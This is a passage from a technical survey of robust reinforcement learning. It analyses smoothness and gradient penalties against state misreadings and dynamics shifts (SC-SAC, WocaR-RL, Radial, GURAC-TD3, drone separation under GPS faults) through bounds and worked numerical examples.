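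This penalty contains no values or rewards, so it cannot replace a penalty on ∇V. If the cart always brakes, the policy penalty is zero and a misreading does no harm, but moving the cart from far to near still lowers its value from 6 to 4. Conversely, suppose coasting at the far position and braking at the near one each earn 5, while the opposite choices earn nothing. The original policy then has a value of 5 in both places, so moving the cart leaves the value unchanged, but a misreading loses all 5.

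A smooth policy can nevertheless limit the slope of V. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and, per unit of change in the state or the action, the reward changes by at most 1 and the next state by at most 0.9. If the action changes by at most L per unit of state, then with γ = 0.99 the Lipschitz constant of V is at most

(1 + L) / (1 − 0.891(1 + L)),

provided the denominator is positive. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0 lowers this bound from 55 to 9.2. It cannot reach zero because the state affects the reward and the next state even if the action never changes.

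Too much smoothing can also do harm. When a heavier torso tips the hopper forward, the hopper has to push back harder, and it will fall if its policy hardly reacts to its input.

Policy smoothing may also help because real robots have noisy sensors as well as a mass that differs from the simulated one, and because the penalty sometimes improves training in general. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues raised PPO's return from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack, and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks. They attacked only the observations, so their results do not show whether smoothing helps when mass or friction changes.

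### How much misreadings can cost

Zhang and colleagues justify their penalty with a bound on the performance gap G, the nominal return minus the return under the worst misreadings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in September 2026. The new bound is

G ≤ κD, with κ = 2R_max/(1 − γ)².

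R_max is the largest absolute reward. D is the total variation distance between the action distributions for the true reading and the worst false one, averaged over the states the policy normally visits. The 2020 bound used the largest such distance over all states. Its constant was 2R_max[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] because the proof left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term.

For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, but the old bound can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a mistake, and −1 at that step and every later one. It never makes the mistake with correct readings, but misreadings cause it with probability 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.5, misreadings reduce the agent's value from 2 to 1.27. This loss of 0.73 exceeds the old bound of 0.6 but not the corrected one of 0.8.

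Even the corrected bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy can lose at most 200, and the bound already reaches 200 at D = 0.01.

Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other regularisers, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial penalises the loss from the worst actions that misreadings could cause, measured by the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), which compares an action's value with the policy's average. WocaR-RL trains a second critic on worst-case returns and favours actions with high values under this critic. Both bounds add a multiple of D to the regulariser's own term, and Andam and colleagues believe this is why the methods work better when combined with a smoothness penalty.

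This explanation makes sense for Radial, whose own term estimates the loss as if the misreadings did not affect which states the agent visits. The multiple of D covers the error from that assumption. The WocaR-RL bound adds nothing to G ≤ κD, because its own term equals −G by a standard identity and G ≤ −G + 2κD simplifies to the same inequality.

All these methods weight their penalty by a factor λ, which designers usually choose by trial and error and keep fixed. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss, for example 20% of the current return. They raise λ while the estimated bound on G exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. For WocaR-RL, they use a related rule that the worst-case return must not fall from one update to the next.

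The loose bound is a problem here too. The return is at most 100R_max when γ = 0.99, so a 20% limit requires D to be at most 0.001. If D rarely gets that low during training, λ will mostly rise, and the limit will mainly determine how fast it rises. Andam and colleagues also replace R_max with the largest absolute reward in the runs collected with the current policy and drop some terms of the bound, so the limit is not a guarantee.

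Each method was tested on three simulated robots against 2,328 attackers per robot. The attackers came from three families, including one from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) that trains a second agent to choose the misreadings. The table gives the lowest return across the three families.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
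| Smoothness penalty, fixed λ | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Smoothness penalty, adaptive λ | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial and smoothness, fixed λ | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Radial and smoothness, adaptive λ | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL and smoothness, fixed λ | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| WocaR-RL and smoothness, adaptive λ | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

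Adding the smoothness penalty helped Radial and WocaR-RL on every robot. The adaptive weight beat the fixed weight in six of nine comparisons, once by only 6 points, but did much worse for WocaR-RL on Walker2d. It can also lower the return when nobody attacks. With the smoothness penalty alone, the hopper's return without an attack was 2,276 with the adaptive weight and 3,555 with the fixed one. Each figure comes from the agent that did best under attack among several candidates, so a typical training run would probably do worse.

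### Misread aircraft positions

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated delivery drones to keep apart by adjusting their speed. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position to the others, so GPS faults corrupt both a drone's reading of its own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours. In the model, an adversary falsifies the readings with probability R at each step, by up to 60 metres in each coordinate, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading.

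This is a misreading problem, since the drones stay where they are. But Zongo and colleagues use the value

r + γ[(1 − R) V(s̃) + R min over x of V(x)],

where V(x) is the value of truly being at x. The correct value would be that of acting on the reading x while still at s̃, which is Σ_b π(b | x) Q(s̃, b). With R = 1, the formula contains the same inner minimisation as the SC-MDP.

Zhang and colleagues had warned against this substitution in 2020. For the cart at the far position, it gives 4 when the true worst case is 6. At the near position, the adversary chooses the correct reading, so the substitution again gives 4, but the true worst case is 0. An adversary that minimises V(x) chooses readings that make the situation seem dangerous, and a drone will probably take care if its readings show another drone close by. A misreading that hides a nearby drone may be more harmful.

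An adversary that minimises V(x) can be weak. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, it lowered the return of ordinary PPO only from 4,620 to 4,589, while the strongest attack lowered it to 914.

The substitution also invalidates one of the guarantees in the aircraft study. Zongo and colleagues correctly show that a policy with similar action distributions for true and false readings loses little in one step. Their extension of this result to the value defined above fails for a policy that ignores its input. Such a policy has identical action distributions for both readings, so their bound on the loss is zero, but V(x) can be far below V(s̃).

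The training itself is less affected. Zongo and colleagues use a linear approximation of V, whose error they bound, to find the false reading, and the drones then act on that reading in the simulator. Rewards depend on the drones' true positions, so the approximation affects which misreadings the drones train on, but not how the simulator scores the results.

In simulation, the robust policy kept near mid-air collisions (approaches within 100 metres) close to zero up to a corruption rate of about 35%, compared with about 25% for a policy trained on clean readings. At a corruption rate of 95%, the robust policy had roughly 5 near collisions per episode and the ordinary one had about 18. These are averages over 100 episodes.

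The training also included a smoothness penalty and a second penalty that kept the policy close to the ordinary policy on clean readings. Drones trained with only the smoothness penalty had many near collisions even when all readings were correct. With only the second penalty, performance fell sharply beyond a corruption rate of about 50%, so the smoothness penalty seems to matter mostly at high corruption rates.

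Zongo and colleagues compared their method only with the ordinary policy, so the results do not show whether their adversary is better than random noise or a more exact search. In their model, each step's corruption is independent of the last. Real GPS spoofing often shifts a reported position slowly in one direction, and the researchers expect their method's advantage to shrink against such an attack.

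## Replacing the worst nearby state by a gradient penalty

The SC-MDP requires the lowest value in a state ball for every transition in every update. With the settings of Kuang and colleagues, a training run makes about a million updates on 256 transitions each, so the critic alone would need about 256 million searches. Herremans and colleagues run such searches in their planner, moving each predicted next state down the normalised gradient of the value in small steps and pulling it back whenever it leaves a 2-norm ball. Kuang and colleagues rejected repeated gradient descent as too computationally demanding, partly because V at each point is an average over actions, which takes several samples to estimate. Their substitute needs only the gradient at the centre of the ball.

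### From a search to a formula

For a small shift δ away from a state s,

V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) + ∇V(s) · δ.

V(s) does not depend on δ, so the worst shift is the one that minimises ∇V(s) · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The ball is symmetric, so the lowest value of this product is minus its highest, and the highest is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. This gives

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) − ε ‖∇V(s)‖*.

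For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the 1-norm, so the penalty is ε‖∇V(s)‖₁. The adversary shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers V.

Take the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.005, the value that Kuang and colleagues use.

| Norm that limits the shift | Worst shift | Dual norm of the gradient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | (−0.005, 0.005, −0.005) | 3.5 | 0.0175 |
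| 2-norm | (−0.0044, 0.0022, −0.0011) | 2.29 | 0.0115 |
| 1-norm | (−0.005, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.010 |

The choice of norm matters more when the state has more coordinates. If all 11 entries of a hopper's gradient have the same size, the maximum-norm ball gives a penalty 3.3 times that of the 2-norm ball and 11 times that of the 1-norm ball. The same ε can therefore produce different amounts of caution on robots with different numbers of coordinates.

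For the 2-norm, one normalised gradient step from the centre of the ball to its edge ends at the same worst shift as the penalty implies. The search of Herremans and colleagues can then evaluate the value there and keep moving, whereas the penalty assumes that the slope at the centre holds all the way to the edge.

### Which average of the gradient

The derivation so far treats one next state at a time. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, consider a whole distribution and ask how fast the worst expected loss grows as the radius of a Wasserstein set increases from zero. Let G = ‖∇V(s̃)‖* be the size of the gradient at the next state s̃. In terms of values, their theorem says that for a set of order p and a small radius ε, the worst expected value is approximately

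E[V(s̃)] − ε (E[G^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent q comes from the way the adversary shares its budget. Moving s̃ by a distance t lowers V by about G × t, and the budget requires E[tᵖ] ≤ εᵖ. By Hölder's inequality,

E[G × t] ≤ (E[G^q])^(1/q) × (E[tᵖ])^(1/p),

so the loss is at most ε (E[G^q])^(1/q). The adversary reaches this limit by making t proportional to G^(q − 1), which is the same as G^(1/(p − 1)), the rule that the dual formula gave earlier.

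In the earlier example with slopes of 10 and 30, this formula gives the root mean square for order 2, where q = 2, and the plain mean for the state ball, where p is infinite and q = 1.

The difference is large when only a few next states are steep. Suppose G is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and let ε = 0.005.

| Order p | Exponent q | Average of G | Distance each steep sample moves | First-order loss |
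|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

An order-2 adversary uses its whole budget on the steep 1% of next states and does ten times as much damage as the state ball. No single larger ε would make the plain mean a substitute for the root mean square in general, because the two differ by a factor of 10 here but are equal when all the next states are equally steep.

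The plain mean is also easier to estimate from SAC's data. With a single stored next state, the mean and the root mean square both equal the size of the gradient there, and averaging this size over many updates gives the mean. To estimate the root mean square, the agent would need several next states for the same state and action.

In a simulator without random noise, only one next state can follow each state and action, so every order p > 1 gives the same penalty. This fits the earlier example of a cliff near a certain outcome, where the loss was 10εᵖ. For p > 1 that loss shrinks faster than ε, so the penalty, which is first-order in ε, is zero even though some loss remains.

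The theorem requires V to have a continuous gradient that grows no faster than the (p − 1)th power of the distance from the origin, and the next state to have probability zero of lying on the boundary of the state space. A robot whose joint often rests against its stop violates the second condition. Bartl and colleagues also assume an order strictly between 1 and infinity and a strictly convex norm for the gradient. Kuang and colleagues use an order outside this range and the 1-norm, which is not strictly convex, so the theorem as stated does not cover their case.

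*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) covers both. Its version allows any norm and includes order infinity, but it limits how quickly the gradient may change between states. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for maximum-norm distances and the 1-norm of the gradient, for finite orders above 1. A critic built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has kinks, so it does not strictly satisfy any of these smoothness conditions.

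### A small penalty changes little by itself

Bartl and colleagues also prove that re-optimising the decision for the worst case brings no first-order gain over the best nominal decision. For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable setting a, its nominal value is 10 − a², and the size of its gradient is 4 − a. The penalised value is

10 − a² − ε(4 − a),

which is highest at a = ε/2. With ε = 0.005, the penalty is about 0.02, and changing a from 0 to its best value recovers only about 0.000006 of it.

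Their theorem concerns a single decision, and small gains can add up over a long run. Still, it suggests that training with a very small ε helps little against shifts of that size. It can help more against larger shifts. If V keeps the same slope over a distance of 0.5, the same change in a is worth about 0.0012, some 200 times as much.

The exception is a task with several policies that are equally good under the nominal kernel. The penalty then favours the one with the smallest average gradient, and the resulting gain is of first order in ε. A walking robot may well have many gaits of nearly equal value, so this case could be important in practice.

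### The Lipschitz constant at order 1

At order 1 the exponent q is infinite, so the average of G becomes its largest value. The loss is then at most εL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. This is the bound given earlier for a single step, and Gao and colleagues state it for any radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* specifies that L must be defined with the same norm as the transport distance. L depends on V across the whole state space, including states that the nominal kernel never reaches.

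The bound is exact only if the adversary can use its entire budget where the function is steepest. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the condition that the function attains its Lipschitz constant at infinity. For a value function V, this means that the average rate at which V falls approaches L as the distance grows. Gao and colleagues prove equality for linear predictors, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a function whose slope approaches its maximum far from the origin. A linear value function on an unbounded state space also meets the condition.

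Robot states are bounded, so this condition fails for them. Liu and colleagues add another condition for bounded spaces. It requires a state s₀ such that the next state has positive probability of landing arbitrarily close to s₀, and V falls at rate L all the way from s₀ to another state at least a fixed distance away. The bound is then exact only in the limit of small ε, although they state that it is exact. Suppose the next state is uniform between −1 and 0, and V is flat up to 0 and then falls at rate 1 until the state space ends at 1. The condition holds with s₀ = 0. For ε = 0.1 the bound gives a loss of 0.1, but the true loss is about 0.095, because almost every next state has to move some distance where V is flat before V starts to fall.

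When the bound is exact for every state and action, the penalty lowers every target by the same amount, γεL, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged as long as no episode ends early. An order-1 adversary on an unbounded space can therefore lower every value without changing which actions are best. The state ball's penalty instead depends on the slope around each next state, so it can steer the agent away from steep regions.

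### State-conservative soft actor-critic

Kuang and colleagues add the penalty to SAC and call the result state-conservative soft actor-critic (SC-SAC). The agent collects and stores transitions from the ordinary training environment as before. The policy computes an action a = μ(s, ξ) from the state s and a random draw ξ from a standard normal distribution, which makes the gradients easier to compute.

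For each stored transition, the critic's target is

y = r + γ [Q̄(s′, a′) − ε ‖∇Q̄(s′, a′)‖₁ − α log π(a′ | s′)], with a′ = μ(s′, ξ).

Q̄ is the lower of the two slow copies' estimates, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to s′. Both critics then take a gradient step towards y, as in SAC.

The actor's step uses the current critics instead of the slow copies. It raises the average, over stored states s and random draws ξ, of

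Q(s, a) − ε ‖∇Q(s, a)‖₁ − α log π(a | s), with a = μ(s, ξ).

As in SAC, the algorithm then adjusts the temperature α and moves the slow copies towards the current critics. The only new setting is ε.

In the earlier SAC example, the target was about 202.29. With the gradient (2, −1, 0.5), the penalty lowers the target by only 0.017. If the gradient has a 1-norm of 200, the penalty is 1 and the target falls to about 201.30.

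Kuang and colleagues chose ε by grid search on the hopper. For a new task, they suggest starting the search at an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5% of the original objective. This rule depends on the critic's slope, not on an estimate of how far the dynamics might shift the robot. A penalty of this size can also lower values by much more than 0.5%. If it removed 0.5% of the next value at every step, the effective discount factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.985, and an agent that earns 1 per step forever would have a value of 67 instead of 100.

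In SC-SAC, the critic's gradient penalty is part of the target, so it lowers the value of actions that lead to steep regions but does not train the critic to be flat there. This is unlike the gradient penalties that Gao and colleagues mention for training image classifiers and generative networks, which are part of the loss, so training directly reduces the network's gradient.

The entropy term also depends on the state, since a policy may be more random in some states than in others. A penalty on the gradient of the full SAC value would include the gradient of this term. Kuang and colleagues penalise only the gradient of Q, so their adversary does not account for the effect of a state shift on entropy.

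### The missing norm

The printed equations for SC-SAC leave out the norm in the two formulas above, so they subtract a vector, ε∇Q, from a number. If a program summed the vector's entries instead of taking a norm, the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) would give a penalty of 0.0075 instead of 0.0175, and (−2, −1, −0.5) would give a bonus of 0.0175. The derivation clearly requires the 1-norm, but there seems to be no released code to confirm how Kuang and colleagues applied it.

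Adding the norm does not fully restore the derived penalty, because the order of two operations has changed. The derivation first averages Q over the policy's actions, which gives V, and then takes the norm of the gradient. The printed equations average over actions last. With g(ξ) for the gradient at the action that the draw ξ produces, the two penalties are

ε ‖E[g(ξ)]‖₁ in the derivation and ε E[‖g(ξ)‖₁] in the equations with a norm added.

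By Jensen's inequality, the second penalty is at least as large as the first. Suppose two equally likely actions have gradients (3, −4) and (−1, 2). Their average is (1, −1), with a 1-norm of 2, but the average of their 1-norms is (7 + 3)/2 = 5. The two penalties are equal if no coordinate of the gradient changes sign between actions, and in particular if the policy is deterministic.

The larger penalty corresponds to a stronger adversary, which sees which action the policy has drawn before picking the shift. In the example, it can choose one shift for the first action and the opposite shift for the second, while the SC-MDP's adversary must choose a single shift for both.

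The larger penalty is also easier to compute. SAC samples one action per state, and the 1-norm of that action's gradient is an unbiased estimate of E[‖g(ξ)‖₁]. The derived penalty would require averaging the gradients of several actions before taking the norm.

### The path through the action

The notation ∇Q(s, μ(s, ξ)) leaves open whether the action stays fixed when the state shifts. In the SC-MDP it does not, because the agent sees the shifted state and responds to it. The gradient therefore needs both terms of the earlier chain rule:

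g = ∇ₛQ + Mᵀ∇ₐQ,

with M, the action's sensitivity to the state, taken at a fixed ξ.

Leaving out the second term can make the penalty too large or too small. Suppose that, in one dimension, Q rises by 3 per unit of state and falls by 2 per unit of action. For each unit of state, the value changes by 3 − 2 = 1 if the action rises by 1, and by 3 + 2 = 5 if the action falls by 1. A program that holds the action fixed would compute 3 in both cases. Without the second term, the average of ∇ₛQ is not the gradient of V, so Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees a penalty at least as large as the derived one.

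The critic's update needs only this first gradient, since SAC treats the target as a constant. The actor's objective already contains a gradient, so the actor's update requires differentiating that gradient again with respect to the policy's weights. Automatic differentiation software can do this by keeping the first calculation in memory and working back through it. The penalty adds about a third to the total training time.

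The critics in Kuang and colleagues' listed settings use ReLU units, which make Q piecewise linear in the state and the action together. Within each linear piece, the second derivatives of Q are zero, so a small change in the action does not alter ∇ₛQ or ∇ₐQ. The policy's weights can then affect g only through M. The actor's penalty therefore changes how strongly the policy responds to the state, but does not steer the policy towards actions at which the critic is flatter.

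If the program held the action fixed, M would disappear from g and the actor's penalty would have no effect on training. A version of SC-SAC with the penalty only in the actor's objective would then train exactly like SAC. Kuang and colleagues tested such a version and report that the penalty helped. Unless the improvement was due to chance, their program probably differentiates through the action.

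### Errors in the gradient itself

SC-SAC guards against shifts in the state but treats the critic's gradient as correct. The gradient can also be wrong, because it comes from a neural network trained to match values, not slopes. Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, develops a penalty for such errors.

Qi works in continuous time, where the state moves with an average velocity f(x, u) that depends on the state x and the control u, plus random noise scaled by a matrix σ. The controller minimises cost, so here V is the expected future cost. In the standard robust version of this problem, an adversary adds σh to the velocity and pays a price of ‖h‖²/(2η). Its best choice is h = ησᵀ∇V, which raises the cost by

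(η/2) ‖σᵀ∇V‖²

per unit of time. This penalty contains the square of the gradient because the adversary pays for its disturbance, while the state ball gives it a fixed limit. A slope ten times as steep raises the squared penalty a hundredfold but SC-SAC's penalty only tenfold.

Qi then lets the adversary add an error e to the gradient as well, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. For small ε, this adds approximately

ε ‖f + ησσᵀ∇V‖.

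The vector inside the norm is the state's average velocity under the adversary's disturbance. The formula applies when the error is bounded in the 2-norm. For a bound in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces the 2-norm in the formula, as with the state ball. For example, a limit of ε on each coordinate of the error gives ε times the 1-norm of this velocity.

With η = 0, Qi's penalty is ε‖f‖, which does not depend on the value function V. It accounts for errors in the slope of V, which matter only if the state moves, while SC-SAC's penalty accounts for unexpected shifts in the state, which matter only where V has a slope. A robot at rest on a steep part of V therefore gets a large penalty from SC-SAC and none from Qi, and a robot moving across a flat part gets a penalty only from Qi.

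The velocity appears because the continuous-time equation calculates the change in value from the gradient, as ∇V · f. SC-SAC does not need the gradient for this, since it reads the value of the next state directly from the critic. In SC-SAC, a gradient error affects only the penalty. Suppose each of n coordinates of the gradient could be wrong by up to κ, while the adversary can still shift each coordinate of the state by up to ε. The worst linear loss is then

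ε ‖∇V‖₁ + nεκ.

The extra term is the same in every state, so, as with the Lipschitz constant, it does not change the ranking of actions if no episode ends early. Protection against gradient errors would affect SC-SAC's policy only if the critic's gradient were less reliable in some regions than in others.

Qi also adds the penalty to TD3. The resulting algorithm, GURAC-TD3, leaves the critic's update unchanged and adds

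0.01 × ‖f + ησσᵀ∇ₓQ‖

to the loss that the actor minimises. It needs an estimate of f, and in the experiment Qi assumed that the dynamics were known, whereas SC-SAC needs no model.

The link between this penalty and the theory is weak. With Qi's settings, η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1I, the factor ησσᵀ is only 0.001I, so a gradient of size 100 changes the vector by just 0.1 and the penalty falls mainly on the velocity. The formula should also subtract the gradient term rather than add it, because the theory uses the gradient of a cost and TD3's Q measures reward. Finally, the penalty guards against errors in Q's gradient with respect to the state, which ordinary TD3 never uses because its actor follows the gradient with respect to the action.

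Qi compared GURAC-TD3 with ordinary TD3 on Pendulum, a task in which a motor swings a rod upright, using ten training runs for each. GURAC-TD3 learned steadily, while TD3 failed to converge in some runs. Given the size of the gradient term, the improvement may come from discouraging fast motion and have little to do with gradient errors. Qi also tested both algorithms with random noise added to their actions. GURAC-TD3 had the higher average reward without noise and varied less between runs, but TD3's average fell somewhat less as the noise increased. Qi did not test either algorithm with a changed mass or friction.

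## Where the linear approximation goes wrong

The error of the gradient penalty depends on how sharply V bends inside the state ball.

### A bound on the error

Zongo and colleagues prove a bound for drones that misread their positions. The proof uses only a value function and a set of shifted states, so it also applies when the state itself changes. The allowed shifts form a box in which coordinate i can move by up to κᵢ. When every κᵢ equals ε, the box is the maximum-norm ball of radius ε.

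The bound requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Let H be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, as opposed to L, the Lipschitz constant of V itself:

‖∇V(x) − ∇V(y)‖₂ ≤ H ‖x − y‖₂.

In one dimension, H is the largest absolute value of the second derivative.

When the state shifts from s to s + δ, the change in V is the integral of the slope along the way, ∫ ∇V(s + tδ) · δ dt for t from 0 to 1. The linear approximation uses ∇V(s) · δ instead. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Ht‖δ‖₂, so the approximation is wrong by at most

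∫ Ht ‖δ‖₂² dt = (H/2) ‖δ‖₂² ≤ (H/2) ‖κ‖₂².

This holds for every shift in the box. If two functions differ by at most some amount everywhere, their minima also differ by at most that amount. The linear approximation has its minimum at V(s) − Σ κᵢ |∂V/∂sᵢ|, so

|min V − (V(s) − Σ κᵢ |∂V/∂sᵢ|)| ≤ (H/2) ‖κ‖₂².

For n coordinates with the same radius ε, the error bound is Hnε²/2. Halving the radius halves the penalty but quarters the bound. With the hopper's 11 coordinates and ε = 0.005, the bound is about 0.00014H. If the gradient has a 1-norm of 20, the penalty is 0.1, and H must be below about 73 to guarantee an error of less than a tenth of the penalty.

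The aircraft study uses large radii. A misreading of 60 metres in both coordinates shifts a drone's measured position by 85 metres, and the reward drops by 1 when two drones come within 100 metres of each other. The true value function can therefore jump inside the box, in which case no finite H exists.

### Peaks and valleys

The value function V(s) = −1000s² has a narrow peak at s = 0. The slope there is 0, so the penalty is 0. But at the edge of a ball of radius ε = 0.05 around the peak, V is −1000 × 0.05² = −2.5, so the true loss is 2.5. For this function, H is 2000 and the bound is also 2.5, so no smaller bound can hold for every function with the same H.

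Suppose the value function is a valley, V(s) = 1000s², and take a ball of the same radius, 0.05, around s = 0.02. The slope there is 40, so the penalty is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0. But the lowest point in the ball is s = 0, where V is 0, so the true loss is only V(0.02) = 0.4.

The penalty is too small where the value function is concave, because the function lies below its tangent there, and too large where it is convex, because the function lies above its tangent. Kuang and colleagues assumed convexity to derive the state ball, and under that assumption the penalty can err only by being too large. But a good policy steers towards states of high value, so it probably spends much of its time near peaks, where the value function is concave and the penalty is too small.

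These errors can change which action looks best. Suppose three actions earn the same reward and each leads to a certain next state.

| Next state | V | Penalty | Penalised value | Lowest value in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a narrow peak, 10 − 1000s² at s = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| An even slope of 4 | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Side of a narrow valley, 9.6 + 1000s² at s = 0.02 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

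The penalised values rank the peak first and the valley last, but the true worst values rank them the other way round.

Randomness in the next state makes narrow peaks easier to detect. For V = −1000s², the penalty at any s is 100|s| and the true loss is 100|s| + 2.5. If the next state is normally distributed around the peak with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average penalty is about 1.6 and the average loss is about 4.1. For a broader peak, V = −10s², both averages are a hundred times smaller. The average penalty still underestimates the average loss, but it favours the broad peak over the narrow one. In a deterministic simulator, SAC's random actions provide some of this randomness.

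### Kinks in ReLU critics

At a boundary between two linear pieces of a ReLU critic, the gradient jumps, so no finite H exists there. For these critics, Zongo and colleagues replace the bound by

G ‖κ‖₂,

where G is the largest 2-norm difference between the gradient at the centre and the gradient anywhere else in the box. The proof is the same, with G in place of Ht‖δ‖₂. If the whole box lies within one linear piece, G is 0 and the penalty is exact.

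For example, let V be 10 up to s = 0.01 and then fall at a rate of 200. At s = 0 with ε = 0.05, the penalty is 0, the true loss is 200 × 0.04 = 8 and the bound is 200 × 0.05 = 10. With ε = 0.005, the ball does not reach the kink, so the penalty is exact.

A smaller radius helps less when the kink is right next to the current state. If V starts to fall immediately to the right of s = 0, then at a state just to the left the penalty is 0, while the true loss is close to 200ε for any ε. The error then shrinks in proportion to the radius, as a penalty does, rather than to its square. A wide network has many pieces, so a ball of useful size may well cross several boundaries between them, although the jumps in the gradient may be small.

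Zongo and colleagues' critic combines information about neighbouring drones through an attention layer whose weights vary smoothly with the input. The critic therefore curves between its kinks and is not quite piecewise affine, although they describe it that way. The bound with G still holds, but G can be nonzero even when the box contains no kink.

### A slope without limit

In the doubling example of Wang and Blanchet, Lipschitz dynamics and rewards produced a value function with infinite slope at 0. That function, √x, is one case of V(x) = x^α, with α between 0 and 1 and γ = 2^(−α). For x below ½ the reward is 0, so the Bellman equation is V(x) = γV(2x), and differentiating it gives

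V′(x) = 2γ V′(2x).

For α = 0.5, the factor 2γ is about 1.41, so the slope grows by 41% each time x halves.

The following table uses α = 0.5 and ε = 0.005.

| x | V | Slope | Penalty | True loss in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 7.1 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.224 | 2.2 | 0.0112 | 0.0115 |

At x = 0.0001, the penalty is 25 times the largest possible loss, and the penalised value is −0.24, even though no reward is negative. At x = 0.005, the penalty is only half the true loss.

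The square root is concave, so curvature alone would make the penalty too small everywhere. The penalty is too large near 0 because the state space ends there. The formula assumes that x can fall by 0.005, but from 0.0001 it can fall by only 0.0001. If the program limited each coordinate's shift to the distance from its boundary, the penalty would be 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, which is much closer to the true loss of 0.01. Doing this for a robot requires knowing limits such as joint stops.

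### How a Wasserstein adversary limits the slope

In the doubling example, an order-1 adversary with radius 0.005 can move the whole next state from 2x to 0 whenever x is at most 0.0025. The robust value is therefore 0 in that range, which removes the steepest part of the square root.

Wang and Blanchet's general theorem gives an explicit limit on the slope. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max and change by at most ℓ per unit of the current state. Suppose also that the nominal next-state distributions from any two states x and y are at most L_P‖x − y‖ apart in the order-p Wasserstein distance. Their bound then implies that the optimal robust value for radius ε has a Lipschitz constant of at most

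ℓ + p 2^(p−1) L_P V_max/ε, with V_max = R_max/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the adversary's options at x and y. Any distribution within ε of the nominal one at x is within ε + L_P‖x − y‖ of the nominal one at y. Apart from the direct change in reward, the worst value at x is therefore no lower than the worst value at y with this larger radius. At order 1, the multiplier λ in the dual need not exceed V_max/ε, so raising the radius by ρ lowers the worst value by at most ρV_max/ε. Together, these steps bound the difference between the values at x and y.

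The result extends to unbounded state spaces and rewards that grow with distance. The robust value is then locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded in every bounded region but may increase farther out.

For the doubling example with order 1 and ε = 0.005, L_P is 2 and V_max is 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most about 401. This bound is finite but weak, since the nominal slope at x = 0.0001 was only 50.

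Multiplying the bound by ε gives a limit on the penalty, but the factor 1/ε cancels, so the theorem still allows a penalty of about L_P V_max however small the radius is. In the example, this is 2, twice the highest value in the task. The theorem therefore rules out an infinite penalty for the exact robust value, but not one that is far too large.

It also does not guarantee a finite H, because a Lipschitz function can have kinks. It concerns the optimal policy's value under a finite-order set, while SC-SAC's critic estimates the value of the agent's current policy. If that policy changes abruptly between neighbouring states, its value may too.

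### Why repeated updates may not settle

The exact update for the state ball is a contraction because the minimum over a ball depends only on the function's values. This argument doesn't extend to the gradient penalty, because two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes.

The counterexample that follows for the penalised update is a new derivation, not a published result, but it is easy to check by hand. Let

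V₁(x) = 0 and V₂(x) = 0.01 sin(10000x).

The value functions V₁ and V₂ differ by at most 0.01. Both are 0 at x = 0, but V₂ has a slope of 0.01 × 10000 = 100 there. Suppose some action leads to x = 0 with certainty, and let ε = 0.005 and γ = 0.99. The penalty is 0 for V₁ and 0.5 for V₂, so the two penalised updates differ by 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, almost fifty times the largest difference between V₁ and V₂. The exact update uses the lowest value within ε of x = 0, which is 0 for V₁ and −0.01 for V₂, so its two results differ by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

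A higher frequency would produce a larger factor, so no constant limits how much the penalised update can magnify a difference. The update is therefore not a contraction, and nothing guarantees that repeated updates converge or that there is a single fixed point. They may still converge in practice, since a trained network is unlikely to contain ripples this fine.

The doubling example shows what can happen even without ripples. For x below ½, the penalised update is

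V(x) ← γ [V(2x) − ε |V′(2x)|].

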